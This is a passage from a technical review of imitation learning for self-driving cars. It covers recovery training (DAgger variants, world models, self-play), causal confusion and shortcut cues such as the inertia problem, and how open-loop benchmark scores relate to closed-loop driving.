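For step 3, a customer supervising the car supplies an action only when she takes over. Her intervention shows how to escape the situation but not what the car should have done two seconds earlier, when a small correction would have been enough. She may also have taken over for an unrelated reason, such as a change of destination. A company could instead pay staff to label recordings, but an hour of driving at 10 decisions a second contains 36,000 inputs to label, and few people can tell the right steering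 angle from a video.

*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) calls this kind of learning in the real world "costly and impractical". Its policy trains in a simulator built from real driving data, and has since handled lane keeping and lane changes in a commercial-style driver-assistance system.

### A programmed expert in simulation

In a simulator, a program can take the human expert's place, because it has access to the exact position and speed of every vehicle. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) used such a program to improve SimLingo, an end-to-end policy that drives from a front camera in the CARLA simulator. Of 68 failures they analysed, 53 involved a collision.

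They traced this to a gap in *time to collision*, the number of seconds before the car would hit another road user if both kept their current speed and direction. Low values are rare in SimLingo's training data but were common when it drove. Zhong and colleagues plot both distributions below 2 seconds but give no single figure for the gap. Some of the gap may come from differences between the training and test routes rather than from the policy's errors.

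Plain DAgger would have taught SimLingo many bad responses. Zhong and colleagues took the two seconds before each collision and calculated what would have happened if the car had followed the expert's advice. In about 30% of these samples it would still have crashed, because the standard expert, PDM-Lite, follows a fixed path and mostly reacts by braking. They made three changes:

- The expert also tries paths shifted sideways by up to 3 metres.
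- It takes over when braking is no longer enough but a shifted path still avoids the collision. In a separate run it takes over after the policy has failed, to demonstrate recovery.
- It plans only around road users within SimLingo's field of view, since SimLingo can't learn to react to a car that its camera doesn't show.

The new data consisted of about 51,000 samples, or about 43 minutes at 20 frames a second. On four data-centre GPUs, collecting the samples took about 15 hours and fine-tuning took 3 to 4 hours, compared with 35 hours for the original training.

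| Test | SimLingo | After RoG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive, success rate | 67.3% | 73.5% |
| Longest6 v2 (long routes), driving score | 22 | 44 |
| Fail2Drive, familiar routes, success rate | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| Fail2Drive, shifted routes, success rate | 55.0% | 66.0% |

The driving score runs from 0 to 100 and combines progress along the route with penalties for infractions. It doubled on Longest6 v2, whose routes are about ten times as long as Bench2Drive's. One would expect such a gain on long routes if errors now compound less.

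The improvement on shifted routes is more surprising, because these contain objects and layouts that were missing from training. SimLingo often drove at full speed into a vehicle blocking the whole road, whereas the retrained policy usually stopped. Zhong and colleagues suggest that practice in the moments just before collisions taught it a general response to a blocked path. Such a response would help under external shift, but when a wall stood across the road, the retrained policy succeeded in only 20% of runs, compared with 100% on the matching familiar route. In the example they show, it braked too late. Retraining also lowered a combined score from 87 to 81 on routes that test robustness to harmless changes, apparently because it made the policy too cautious around oddly placed roadworks. The success rates for single scenarios are all multiples of 10%, so they are probably based on few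 runs.

The expert that drove better did not produce the better policy. PDM-Lite completes 92% of Bench2Drive routes, compared with 82% for the modified expert, but conventional DAgger with PDM-Lite produced a policy with a success rate of only 66.7%, close to SimLingo's starting rate. This comparison also changed the timing of the takeovers, so the choice of expert doesn't explain the whole difference.

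### Using the logged path as the teacher

Yadav and colleagues train a network to return to a car's logged path without help from an expert. The network predicts the car's path for the next six seconds from a map and the recent positions of nearby road users. In training, the simulated car follows the first two seconds of the predicted path and usually ends up slightly off the logged one. The network then predicts again from there, and the loss compares this new prediction with the rest of the original log. The process repeats after another two seconds.

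If the gradient can flow back through the car's movement, training can reduce the later loss by changing the earlier prediction so that the car arrives somewhere the next prediction is easy. The network then gets little practice at correcting drift. When Yadav and colleagues allowed this, the collision rate was lowest at the replanning interval used in training. Blocking the gradient helped the network cope with replanning intervals shorter than the one used in training.

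They compared this training with the ordinary kind on three datasets, replanning every half second:

| Dataset | Collisions, ordinary | Collisions, rollouts | Off road, ordinary | Off road, rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 3.95% | 3.08% | 5.65% | 1.86% |
| DeepScenario | 4.46% | 2.92% | 22.28% | 8.62% |
| Argoverse 2 | 2.84% | 2.35% | 16.67% | 15.07% |

On nuScenes, the two networks had the same collision rate for the first 1.5 seconds, then their rates diverged. When each made a single six-second prediction without replanning, they performed equally well. The benefit therefore comes from errors growing more slowly, not from better prediction in general.

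Fleet logs suit this method because it needs only the recorded path and a few extra predictions per example. But the logged path is a good target only while the car stays near it. If the car reaches a junction two seconds late, the gap in traffic that the human used may have closed. *Lao Siji* (2026), which retrains the production model of the driver-assistance system openpilot in scenes reconstructed from real recordings, found no clear gain from using human logs as targets. Yadav and colleagues did not test unfamiliar objects or weather, and replaying old logs does not add either to the training data.

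### Practising inside a world model

A world model is a network that predicts what happens next from the recent past and an action. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Popov, Degirmenci and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2024) uses one to supply the off-course inputs that the logs lack. The system compresses each camera frame into 512 numbers. The world model predicts the next 512 from the policy's action, and training sometimes continues from this prediction instead of the recorded frame. A loss term measures how far the predicted situation is from the one the human driver was in, and its gradient adjusts the policy's earlier actions. The world model is used only in training, so it adds no computation in the car.

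In one CARLA town, this policy completed 80% of routes without a crash, compared with 30% for a behaviour-cloning version of the same network. Popov and colleagues also forced the steering 30 degrees to one side for 0.3 seconds at a time. In the run they illustrate, the cloned policy hit a guardrail after the second disturbance, while the other policy finished the route. They report that, in their experience, ten times more data did not stop the cloned policy from drifting.

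Popov and colleagues then trained on 450 hours of real driving from NVIDIA's fleet, which took 15 days on 64 GPUs. The resulting policy recovered from an artificial control delay of about 250 milliseconds, but only in simulation, and they give no failure rates for it.

Unlike Yadav and colleagues, they backpropagated gradients through time. They trained the policy and tested it in CARLA at the same rate, 10 steps a second, so their results can't show whether the policy depends on that rate.

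The evidence on external shift is weak. The policy scored 70 out of 100 in a CARLA town and weather absent from training. The expert it learned from, a reinforcement-learning agent with access to information that the policy's camera doesn't provide, scored 88. Popov and colleagues did not run the cloned version there, so the world model may have contributed nothing to the policy's score.

### Reinforcement learning and self-play

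In reinforcement learning, the policy drives and receives a reward $r_t$ at each step, and training increases the expected total

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. A policy that drifts and crashes collects less reward, so it gets direct training in recovery. In *self-play*, copies of the same policy also drive the other vehicles, which creates close encounters that human logs rarely contain.

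Reinforcement learning requires a lot of practice, so *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) used it only for a small teacher network, which received exact object positions instead of images. The teacher trained for 25 billion steps on scenes from real logs. A larger network then drove every vehicle using simple rendered images in which cars and pedestrians are boxes, and the teacher supplied the right path for each situation, as in DAgger. In a trial with a smaller network, this method reached a given score in about 1/3,000 as many steps as reinforcement learning directly from images. The last stage adapted only the perception layers to real camera images.

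On HUGSIM, which tests policies in scenes reconstructed from real recordings, a network that outputs one path scored 33.2 when trained with self-play and 20.7 when trained on human paths. A stronger network that chooses among 64 paths improved much less, from 35.7 to 38.5. Training that network on human logs plus recovery examples from a simulator raised its score to 38.1, so most of its gain was available without self-play.

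A second benchmark, NAVSIM-v2, scores recovery separately from ordinary driving. When the car started from a shifted position and had to recover, self-play raised the single-path network's score from 38.4 to 45.5. From the original logged positions, where human drivers had already shown what to do, the score fell from 65.2 to 60.9.

Self-play could in principle help with external shift caused by other drivers' unfamiliar behaviour, because its simulated drivers range from cautious to aggressive. But in HUGSIM's hardest scenes, where other vehicles try to cause collisions, the stronger network scored 21.6 after self-play and 32.5 after copying humans. Rowe and colleagues found that the self-play policy often gave way and got stuck, while the policy that copied humans drove fast enough to escape. Across all the scenes, the self-play policy collided at lower speeds, averaging 1.95 metres a second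 against 5.27, a difference that can't be seen from the benchmark score alone.

### Gaps in simulators and rewards

Simulator training gives the policy inputs from $d(\pi_\theta, W_{\text{sim}})$, where $W_{\text{sim}}$ is the simulated world. This corrects self-induced shift but introduces an external shift, because the car then drives in the real world $W$.

Other road users are one source of this gap, because in a replayed log they follow their recorded paths whatever the policy does. If the policy brakes earlier than the human did, the car behind may drive into it, and a reward that counts this crash would discourage caution. Yadav and colleagues tried to make the surrounding traffic react, but the traffic mostly reproduced the log. RoG-DAgger's expert also assumes that others won't react, so a manoeuvre it judges safe could fail in real traffic.

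A learned simulator, such as a world model trained on human driving, is least reliable in the situations that matter most for recovery training, because its training data contains few examples of cars half off the road. Short rollouts limit the resulting error. *Long-Horizon Consistent and Interaction-Aware World Models for Multi-Style End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains its policy on 100,000 imagined episodes of 3 seconds each, then refines it in CARLA.

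A reward function requires its designers to decide how to trade safety against progress. Suppose passing a double-parked van earns 10 points, a crash loses 100, and waiting earns nothing. Passing gains points on average whenever the probability of a crash is below $10/110$, or about 9%, which is a reckless risk to accept. If a crash loses 10,000 points, the threshold falls to about 0.1%, and a policy that can't estimate risks that finely may wait behind the van forever. Yadav and colleagues call reinforcement-learning methods unstable to tune for this kind of task.

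Rewards also cover only what the simulator can represent. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator, which represents the world as boxes, leaves out debris, unusual obstacles, weather and lighting. Their perception layers have to match each real image to features from that simpler world. Without the loss term that enforces this match, the single-path network's HUGSIM score fell from 33.2 to 18.5. If a mattress lies on a real motorway, the closest match might be an empty road. The planner would then continue as normal, and nothing in this training would make the car give a warning.

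## Checking whether the policy relies on shortcuts

Recovery training gives a policy practice in more situations, but the policy may still base its actions on a misleading cue. Testing on held-out logs doesn't reveal this shortcut, because the cue accompanies the right action in those logs too.

### A car that never pulls away

Suppose a fleet log stores 10 frames a second and the average stop at a traffic light lasts 30 seconds, or 300 frames. The driver keeps the car still in the first 299 frames and pulls away in the last. A policy that keeps the car still whenever its speed is zero, without using camera images, matches the driver's action in 99.7% of these frames.

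On the road, the car's speed is still zero when the light turns green, so the policy keeps the car stopped. The speed is then zero in the next frame too, and the car never leaves. In the logs, a speed of zero was evidence that a person had just looked at the light and decided to wait, but when the policy drives, it shows only that the policy had kept the car stopped a moment earlier.

Predicting probabilities instead of a single action barely helps. A policy that uses only its speed gets the lowest loss by giving "pull away" a probability of 1/300 on every stopped frame. Its average loss is then

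$$-\tfrac{299}{300}\ln\tfrac{299}{300}-\tfrac{1}{300}\ln\tfrac{1}{300}\;\approx\;0.022 .$$

Learning to read the light can lower the loss by at most 0.022 per stopped frame, so training only weakly favors it. The policy gives "stay" a probability of 99.7% throughout. If the car takes the most probable action, it still never leaves. If it samples actions from these probabilities, it waits another 30 seconds on average after the light turns green, and it sometimes sets off on red. A confidence score would not reveal the problem, because the probability of "stay" is always high.

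Removing the speed input is an imperfect solution because the policy needs its speed to decide how hard to brake, and a few seconds of camera frames reveal the speed anyway. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem, in which the previous action becomes the misleading cue for a policy that receives recent observations.

### Causal confusion

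*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) introduced the formal account of these shortcuts. It splits the input at time $t$ into factors $X^t_1,\dots,X^t_n$. Some cause the expert's action $A^t$, and the rest are "nuisance variables". The previous input and action, $Z^t=(X^{t-1},A^{t-1})$, influence all the factors, so a nuisance variable can predict the expert's action without causing it.

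De Haan and colleagues illustrate this with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Braking lasts for many frames, so a lit indicator predicts braking in the next one. If the camera image includes the dashboard, a policy can learn to brake only when the light is already on. The difference between a cue and a cause shows up when someone switches the light by hand and leaves everything else alone, an intervention written $do(\cdot)$. With invented numbers, for drivers who brake in 10% of all frames:

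$$p(\text{brake}\mid\text{light on})=0.98,\qquad p(\text{brake}\mid do(\text{light on}))=0.10 .$$

Behaviour cloning estimates the probability of each expert action given the observed inputs. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a policy correctly predicts what the expert would do when those inputs are changed by intervention only if it uses the true causes of the expert's actions.

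They also showed that extra information can make a policy worse. When they printed the previous action on the screen in Pong, the cloned policy had a lower loss on held-out data but scored fewer points. For driving, they reproduced results by Wang and colleagues from a realistic video game. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out actions better than one that did not, but it averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other policy. This is weaker evidence than the Pong result because the spread was wide (standard deviations of 5.7 and 2.6).

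Their remedy trains one network to work with any subset of the factors, runs it with different subsets, and keeps the subset that earns the most reward. This took only tens of trial runs on simple control tasks, but they did not test it on realistic driving. Speed would be a difficult case there because it is both a cause of the right action and a misleading cue.

### What Codevilla and colleagues found in 2019

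In the same year, Codevilla, Santana and colleagues measured the problem in the CARLA simulator, in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. Their policy took one camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command as input, and learned from a driving program that had complete information about the scene.

They called the failure at the green light the *inertia problem*. They counted a run as an inertia failure if the car stood still for at least the last 8 seconds before time ran out, with no attempt to use the throttle. The share of these failures rose with the amount of training data.

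More training data also did not improve driving overall. The policy trained on 10 hours did better in most tests than those trained on 2, 50 or 100 hours, particularly in dense traffic and new conditions. Codevilla and colleagues attributed this to dataset bias, since the extra hours mostly repeated common situations. The policy also reacted better to car models and colours that were common in its training data.

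The success rate in dense traffic also varied by up to 42% across twelve training runs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. Starting from a network already trained to recognise images reduced the variation to 38%. Of two such policies examined closely, one crashed into other vehicles more often and the other tended to stop when there was no hazard. Both were trained on the same logs, so the logs did not determine which behaviour a policy would learn.

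As a partial remedy, Codevilla and colleagues made the network predict the car's speed from the image, which forces it to learn visual signs of whether the car should be moving. The success rate in dense traffic rose from 28% to 42% in familiar conditions and from 13% to 24% in a new town with new weather, though some cars still got stuck.

### Driving well on paper without cameras

A policy that relies on the same shortcut can score well on open-loop tests. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) tested a small network on nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives. The network received the car's past path and motion but no camera or laser data, and its average distance from the human path was about 20% lower than that of camera-based systems.

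The past path may have revealed where the human would drive next, because the human had driven it too. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, therefore removed it from the inputs and kept only speed, acceleration, turning angle and the navigation command. The network still averaged 0.35 metres from the human path, compared with 0.37 for VAD, an end-to-end network with six cameras. The car drives straight in 73.9% of the data, so continuing as before is usually close to what the human did.

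They then changed VAD's inputs one at a time:

| Input to VAD | Distance from human path | Collision rate | Crossed the kerb line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Blank camera images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Speed halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% |

Li and colleagues conclude that speed dominates the plan. The blank-image test is better evidence for this than the false-speed test, because a policy that relied on its cameras should have failed without them. A strong reaction to a false speed is partly correct, because a car at rest cannot be where a moving car would be three seconds later. The policy did make some use of the images, since blanking them raised the collision rate by about two thirds, though this change barely shows in the average distance.

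Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, repeated the speed test with the policy in control. On Bench2Drive, VAD's driving score fell from 44 to 15 when its speed input was always zero. Their own network makes one plan from the scene and another from the car's motion, then combines them. Its score fell from 49 to 20. They describe it as much more robust, and its errors are smaller in absolute terms. But on nuScenes, a zero speed input multiplied the distance error by about nine for both networks, so separating the inputs had little effect on relative sensitivity.

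A camera-free network's score depends on the test data. In *DriveE2E* (2025), which contains more varied driving than nuScenes, such a network had the largest open-loop error and the worst closed-loop driving.

### Experts who see more than the learner

A policy also has to rely on a substitute cue when the real cause of the expert's action is missing from its input. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) studied this with PDM-Lite, the programmed expert that also trained SimLingo. PDM-Lite can brake for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, but the learner's sensors can't detect the pedestrian, so the training example shows only braking beside a van.

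Nguyen and colleagues restricted the expert to road users and traffic lights within the learner's view and made it drive more cautiously where the learner would be uncertain, for example at night or in heavy rain. They trained the same network on the same amount of data from the original and modified experts. The modified expert raised the network's score from 22.5 to 34.1 on the long routes of Longest6 v2 and from 83.6 to 84.9 on Bench2Drive. The two experts drove about equally well, so the gain came from demonstrations whose actions could be predicted from the learner's inputs.

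A second mismatch was that the expert followed a detailed route, while the learner received only one target point somewhere ahead. Steering straight toward that point is nearly always right in the training data, but the policy also did so when the point lay across a busy lane or inside an obstacle. Nguyen and colleagues gave the network three points and let it combine them with the scene at an earlier stage of processing. The scores rose further, to 42.1 and 89.3, but the car left its route more often. Steering toward the target had been bringing the car back when it strayed, so weakening this shortcut exposed how poorly the policy recovered without it.

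This shortcut can be in the test software rather than the policy. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that Bench2Drive's standard controller sometimes replaces a policy's steering with steering towards the target point. Disabling this on a ten-route subset reduced the UniAD network's score from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD's stayed at about 52. A program that used no sensors and drove towards the target at a constant 5 metres a second scored 48.6.

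Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to human demonstrations. Human drivers cannot see through vans or know another car's exact acceleration, so the most extreme mismatches disappear in fleet logs. Others remain because the logs omit the driver's reasons. She may slow for a siren, for something she saw by leaning past a pillar, or because she knows that a school is about to let out. The route mismatch probably carries over most directly. If a driver moves left for an exit 400 metres ahead and the log doesn't include her planned route, nothing in it explains the lane change. LEAD's 11.6-point gain can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in fleet data, because the gain depends on how much PDM-Lite knew.

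### Looking inside the network

If a policy responds to other vehicles for the right reason, its internal values should contain information about where those vehicles are going. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, tested this on three policies trained on Waymo's public motion data. One used behaviour cloning, one used reinforcement learning, and one predicted the paths of several vehicles. All three received positions and maps instead of images.

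They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, to predict a vehicle's future position from the network's internal values. In simulated drives that ended in a collision under the first two policies, the signal for the other vehicle became strong only in the last second. That is too late to stop for a stationary obstacle at 20 metres a second, though immediate hard braking could still work at town speeds. Because the sample includes only collisions, it leaves out drives in which an early signal helped the car avoid one, and it doesn't show how often the signal comes late in general.

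Jeon and colleagues also removed other vehicles from the scene, which should make driving easier. Both policies instead left the road more often and made less progress. They apparently used traffic as a cue for where to drive, though the effect shrank with more training data.

In the last experiment, Jeon and colleagues tested whether the policy's predictions affect its plan. They edited the internal values for one nearby vehicle so that they indicated a different future position, and read out the policy's plan before and after. Some edits moved the vehicle's predicted position into the car's path, and others corrected a wrong prediction. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for behaviour cloning, 37 of 58 for reinforcement learning and 40 of 64 for the multi-vehicle model. The predictions therefore affect planning in many cases, and correcting them often improved the plan. But a probe inferred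 the plan, on a grid with cells 12.5 metres wide, and only 34 of the 181 cases tested a correction. The experiment does not establish that the edited policy would have avoided a real crash.

### A test procedure

Routes with altered objects, such as Fail2Drive's, can expose shortcuts too, but they may change several things at once. To test for one particular shortcut, an evaluator has to separate the cue from the cause. For the car at the traffic light, the steps are as follows:

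1. **Name the cause, the cue and the right action.** The cause is the light, the cue is the car's recent motion, and the right action is to cross on green and stop on red. Fix the pass mark now, before anyone sees results.
2. **Remove or swap one input.** Replace the camera frames with frames from another log that has the same speed but a different light, then do the reverse with the speed. Swapping is better than blanking, because a blank image is itself unfamiliar. Mismatched inputs can also confuse a sound policy, so treat this step as a screen.
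3. **Change the cause and hold the cue.** In a simulator or on a test track, start with the car at rest and the lane clear, once with a red light and once with a green one.
4. **Change the cue and hold the cause.** Keep the light green and start the car once at rest and once rolling at 3 metres a second. Repeat both starts with a red light.
5. **Repeat across scenes and training seeds.** Let the policy drive, and switch off any controller that could steer or accelerate in its place.

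Choosing the starting state freely breaks the link between past and present in the logs. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the same idea to find which inputs to hide from a policy, but demonstrates it only on two simple control tasks.

Let $q$ be the share of runs in which the car crosses the stop line within 10 seconds. The two effects are

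$$D_{\text{cause}}=q(\text{green, at rest})-q(\text{red, at rest}),\qquad D_{\text{cue}}=q(\text{green, rolling})-q(\text{green, at rest}).$$

A good driver has a $D_{\text{cause}}$ near 1 and a $D_{\text{cue}}$ near 0. If a policy crosses in 98% of rolling starts on green, 35% of standing starts on green and 1% of standing starts on red, its $D_{\text{cause}}$ is 0.34 and its $D_{\text{cue}}$ is 0.63. The policy responds to the light, but it responds more strongly to its own motion.

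| Effect of the cause | Effect of the cue | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| As large as it should be | Negligible | No sign of this shortcut |
| Too small | Large | Shortcut |
| Too small | Negligible | A different fault, such as failing to detect the light |

The policy counts as relying on a shortcut if the cue changes the action when it shouldn't, the cause fails to change it when it should, and both effects exceed the pass mark by more than chance variation between runs. Red-light runs with a rolling start need a separate check because a car that keeps rolling through red is also repeating its last action. The share of time a car spends standing still is not enough to diagnose a shortcut. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues measured shares between 7% and 48% across eight models, and PDM-Lite, which knows the state of every light, stood still 20% of the time.

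Training with different seeds helps estimate how often the training method produces a shortcut. If one run in five acquires the shortcut, there is a 33% chance ($0.8^5$) that none of five runs will have it, and a 7% chance that none of twelve will. The network that a company installs in its cars could have the shortcut even if runs with other seeds don't, so the evaluator must also test those exact weights. Outsiders usually can't swap inputs, but they can run steps 3 and 4 on a closed track.

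### Why more of the same data need not help

Collecting ten times as many logs doesn't change the proportion of stopped frames in which the driver pulls away. It is still one in 300, so learning to read the traffic light still lowers the average loss by at most 0.022 per stopped frame. If a cue and a cause agree on every logged frame, as they might when the cue is a dashboard light, no amount of such logs can distinguish them.

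More data can help when it includes cases where the shortcut would lead to the wrong action, which may be why the policies in Jeon and colleagues' study depended less on surrounding traffic as their training sets grew. Another option is to record the demonstrator's gaze. *GABRIL* (2025) uses gaze during training to direct the policy towards what the person was looking at, but this requires logs that contain it.

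Engineers can also reweight the frames they already have. If each pull-away frame counts 299 times, pulling away and waiting carry equal weight, and the lowest loss a policy can reach using only its speed rises from 0.022 to $\ln 2$, about 0.69. Reading the light then lowers the loss by up to thirty times as much as before. This weighting is dangerous if the policy still fails to read the light, because the policy will give pulling away a probability of one half on every stopped frame, including those at a red light.

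## Testing in closed loop and under controlled shifts

Swapping inputs can reveal which cue a policy follows, but not whether it can drive the car through a junction. Many published results report only an open-loop measure, the average distance from the human path, which can be low even for a policy that crashes when it drives.

### How a low average hides a crash

Suppose a ten-minute test log contains 6,000 frames, and the policy plans the next three seconds from each one. On 5,980 frames, its plan is on average 0.30 metres from the path the human drove. On the other 20, the human is turning right at a junction at 5 metres a second while the policy plans to go straight on, and its plans are about 4 metres off. The average over the whole log is

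$$\frac{5980\times 0.30+20\times 4}{6000}\approx 0.312\text{ m}.$$

The missed turn adds 1.2 centimetres. A second policy that makes every turn but is always 0.33 metres from the human path scores worse.

In log replay, the mistake also ends without any correction from the policy, because the human driver turns the car. Two seconds later, the camera shows the new street and the policy plans well again. If the policy were in control, the car would travel 10 metres straight ahead in those two seconds, past the turn and towards the far kerb.

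Scoring a policy by its average distance from the human's path can also penalise good driving. If the human passes a parked van at once and the policy first waits for an oncoming car, the two paths are metres apart, though both may be safe. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists this among the structural reasons why open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree.

Some of the disagreement has nothing to do with covariate shift. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) points out that the distance measure evaluates each planned point separately, so it misses jerks and jumps between points that the car then has to follow. The paper's method smooths the path between the car's current motion and the planned endpoint without retraining, and it won a closed-loop challenge in the HUGSIM simulator.

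### What the main types of test leave out

| Type of test | Examples | What the policy sees next | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | nuScenes | The next recorded frame | Effects of the policy's own errors |
| Short simulation | NAVSIM | Nothing, or one image prepared in advance | Errors that build up over a longer drive |
| Game-engine simulator | Bench2Drive, Longest6 v2 and Fail2Drive, all in CARLA | A synthetic image from the car's new position | Real images and real drivers |
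| Reconstructed real scenes | HUGSIM, AlpaSim, Odyssey | A realistic image from the car's new position | Realistic reactions from other road users |

NAVSIM gives the policy one real frame and asks for a four-second plan. A simulator then moves the car along this plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, give the formula for the first version's score:

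$$\text{PDMS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}+5\,\text{EP}}{12}.$$

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable surface. The other terms score time to collision, comfort and progress. A plan that makes half the expected progress but is otherwise faultless scores 0.79, while a plan that leaves the road scores 0. This partly fixes the problem in the example, because the scene with the missed turn now scores 0. But the benchmark still averages over scenes, so a policy that leaves the road in one scene out of 300 loses at most about 0.3 points out of 100.

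A policy can also do well on NAVSIM without seeing the traffic. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced the camera input of DrivoR, a leading planner, with stored features from earlier drives past the same place. These features can reveal the road layout, but not where other cars are now or whether the light is red. The altered planner scored 91.1, compared with 93.7 for the original and 72.9 for a version with neither cameras nor stored features. Löwens and colleagues attribute the small drop partly to the car's initial motion, since a car already braking before a crossing will usually keep braking, and partly to slower driving, which avoids most conflicts within four seconds. The same change reduced performance far more on Bench2Drive and in RealEngine, a simulator built from real scenes. A high NAVSIM score is therefore weak evidence that a policy reacts to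 other road users.

In NAVSIM's second version, the policy makes a second plan from images rendered in advance near the human driver's position four seconds later. It still never sees a view that its own plan produced. To test how much this matters for ordinary turns, *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) ran six published networks through 269 turns in three simulators built from real recordings. The four networks with a NAVSIM score succeeded on 86–95% of planned turns there under a strict rule. In closed loop, the six passed 36% on average, even under a looser rule.

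| Network | NAVSIM v1 score | Turns passed, AlpaSim | Turns passed, Odyssey | Turns passed, HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Recorded human drive | 94.6 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

The network with the lowest NAVSIM score passed the most turns on AlpaSim. Part of its lead may come from selection for this benchmark, because its developers report results on it. Networks with a "home" benchmark, meaning one their developers report results on, passed 64% of turns on it and 36% on the other two.

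Gao and colleagues also found evidence that the networks' own errors cause many of these failures. Inside AlpaSim junctions, garage's plan strayed more than a metre from the human path on 2–3% of frames when it planned from the human's positions, and on 12% when it planned from positions it had reached by itself. Turning the car by 4 degrees at the junction entry made three networks fail 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns that they otherwise passed. Moving it sideways by 5 centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs. The researchers also rotated each plan by the car's heading error, typically a degree or two, which fixed 36 of 71 failed turns. Rotating by the same angle in a random direction fixed 3. The corrections were small, but calculating them requires the human path, which a driving policy doesn't have.

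A policy can also learn to pass a recovery test without driving better. After Gao and colleagues trained their own policy on recoveries from artificial pushes, it completed 23 of 27 turns with a push, compared with 14 for a version trained for the same length of time without those recoveries. When there was no push, it completed no more turns than the other version on any of the three benchmarks.

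Overall scores in reconstructed scenes can hide these failures too. WA-JEPA and garage both score 0.46 on HUGSIM, but WA-JEPA passes 68% of the turns and garage passes 51%. Most HUGSIM scenes contain scripted vehicles, so the score mostly measures reactions to them. A replay of the human drive scores 0.88 without these vehicles and 0.15 with them, because it cannot react to them.

NavSafe-∞ focuses on safety-critical events in reconstructed scenes. Gao and colleagues report that the best of 20 learned policies succeeds in 62% of NavSafe-∞ cases, compared with 81% for a rule-based planner. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) reports a success rate of 29% for the imitation-trained version of ReCogDrive, a network whose published NAVSIM v1 score is 90.8.

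The CARLA simulator renders its own images, so a test can put the car anywhere. Bench2Drive, which Aghajanzadeh and colleagues call the default closed-loop benchmark, has 220 short routes with one difficult situation each. Its driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. The penalty for hitting a vehicle is 0.6, so a car that finishes the route with one such collision and no other infractions scores 60 out of 100. A route counts as a success only if the car completes it without infractions. Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) reached 76.2% success in *BLUE*, the highest among the networks they compare.

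Results on long routes are much worse. HiP-AD succeeds on 69% of Bench2Drive routes but has a driving score of only 7 on Longest6 v2, whose routes are about ten times as long. Multiplying penalties over a longer route explains much of such a drop. If a long route were ten independent stretches, each as hard as a Bench2Drive route, HiP-AD's short-route score of 86.8 would give $0.868^{10}\approx 0.24$, or 24 out of 100. The same estimate for SimLingo is 20, close to its actual 22. HiP-AD scores far below its estimate, which suggests that short routes don't reveal some of its weaknesses, though situations may also be harder or more frequent on the long routes. Ling and colleagues' own network scores 36 on Longest6 v2, below the 44 that SimLingo reached after RoG-DAgger.

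### Do open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving?

Several earlier studies found little agreement between open-loop and closed-loop results. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Dauner and colleagues that found no meaningful correlation between distance from the human path and closed-loop driving performance. In that year's nuPlan Challenge, a planning competition, the best open-loop entry did poorly in closed loop.

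Wang and colleagues compared published results using Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of networks and $d_i$ is the difference between a network's places in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones give $-1$. A good error measure should have a value near $-1$, since the networks with the smallest error should drive best. For distance from the human path and the driving score, Wang and colleagues report $-0.36$ across seven networks. Applying the formula to their published table gives only $-0.14$. Either value suggests a weak relationship, but seven networks are too few to rule out a moderate one.

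NAVSIM's score did much better, correlating at 0.90 with Bench2Drive's driving score across eight networks. This sample is also small, and an approximate 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.5 to 0.98. Among the components of the NAVSIM score, progress was the best predictor (0.83), while collision avoidance correlated at only 0.45. SafeDrive had the best collision score but ranked fifth of eight on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, although they describe the scoring rules behind these figures as counting slow driving separately.

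The 0.90 also doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues' results on turns. Wang and colleagues' networks range from 83 to 94 on NAVSIM and include some much older designs, so even a rough measure can rank most of them correctly. The four networks in the table of turns are within about 5 points of one another. The comparison within that narrow range is more relevant to choosing between two current systems.

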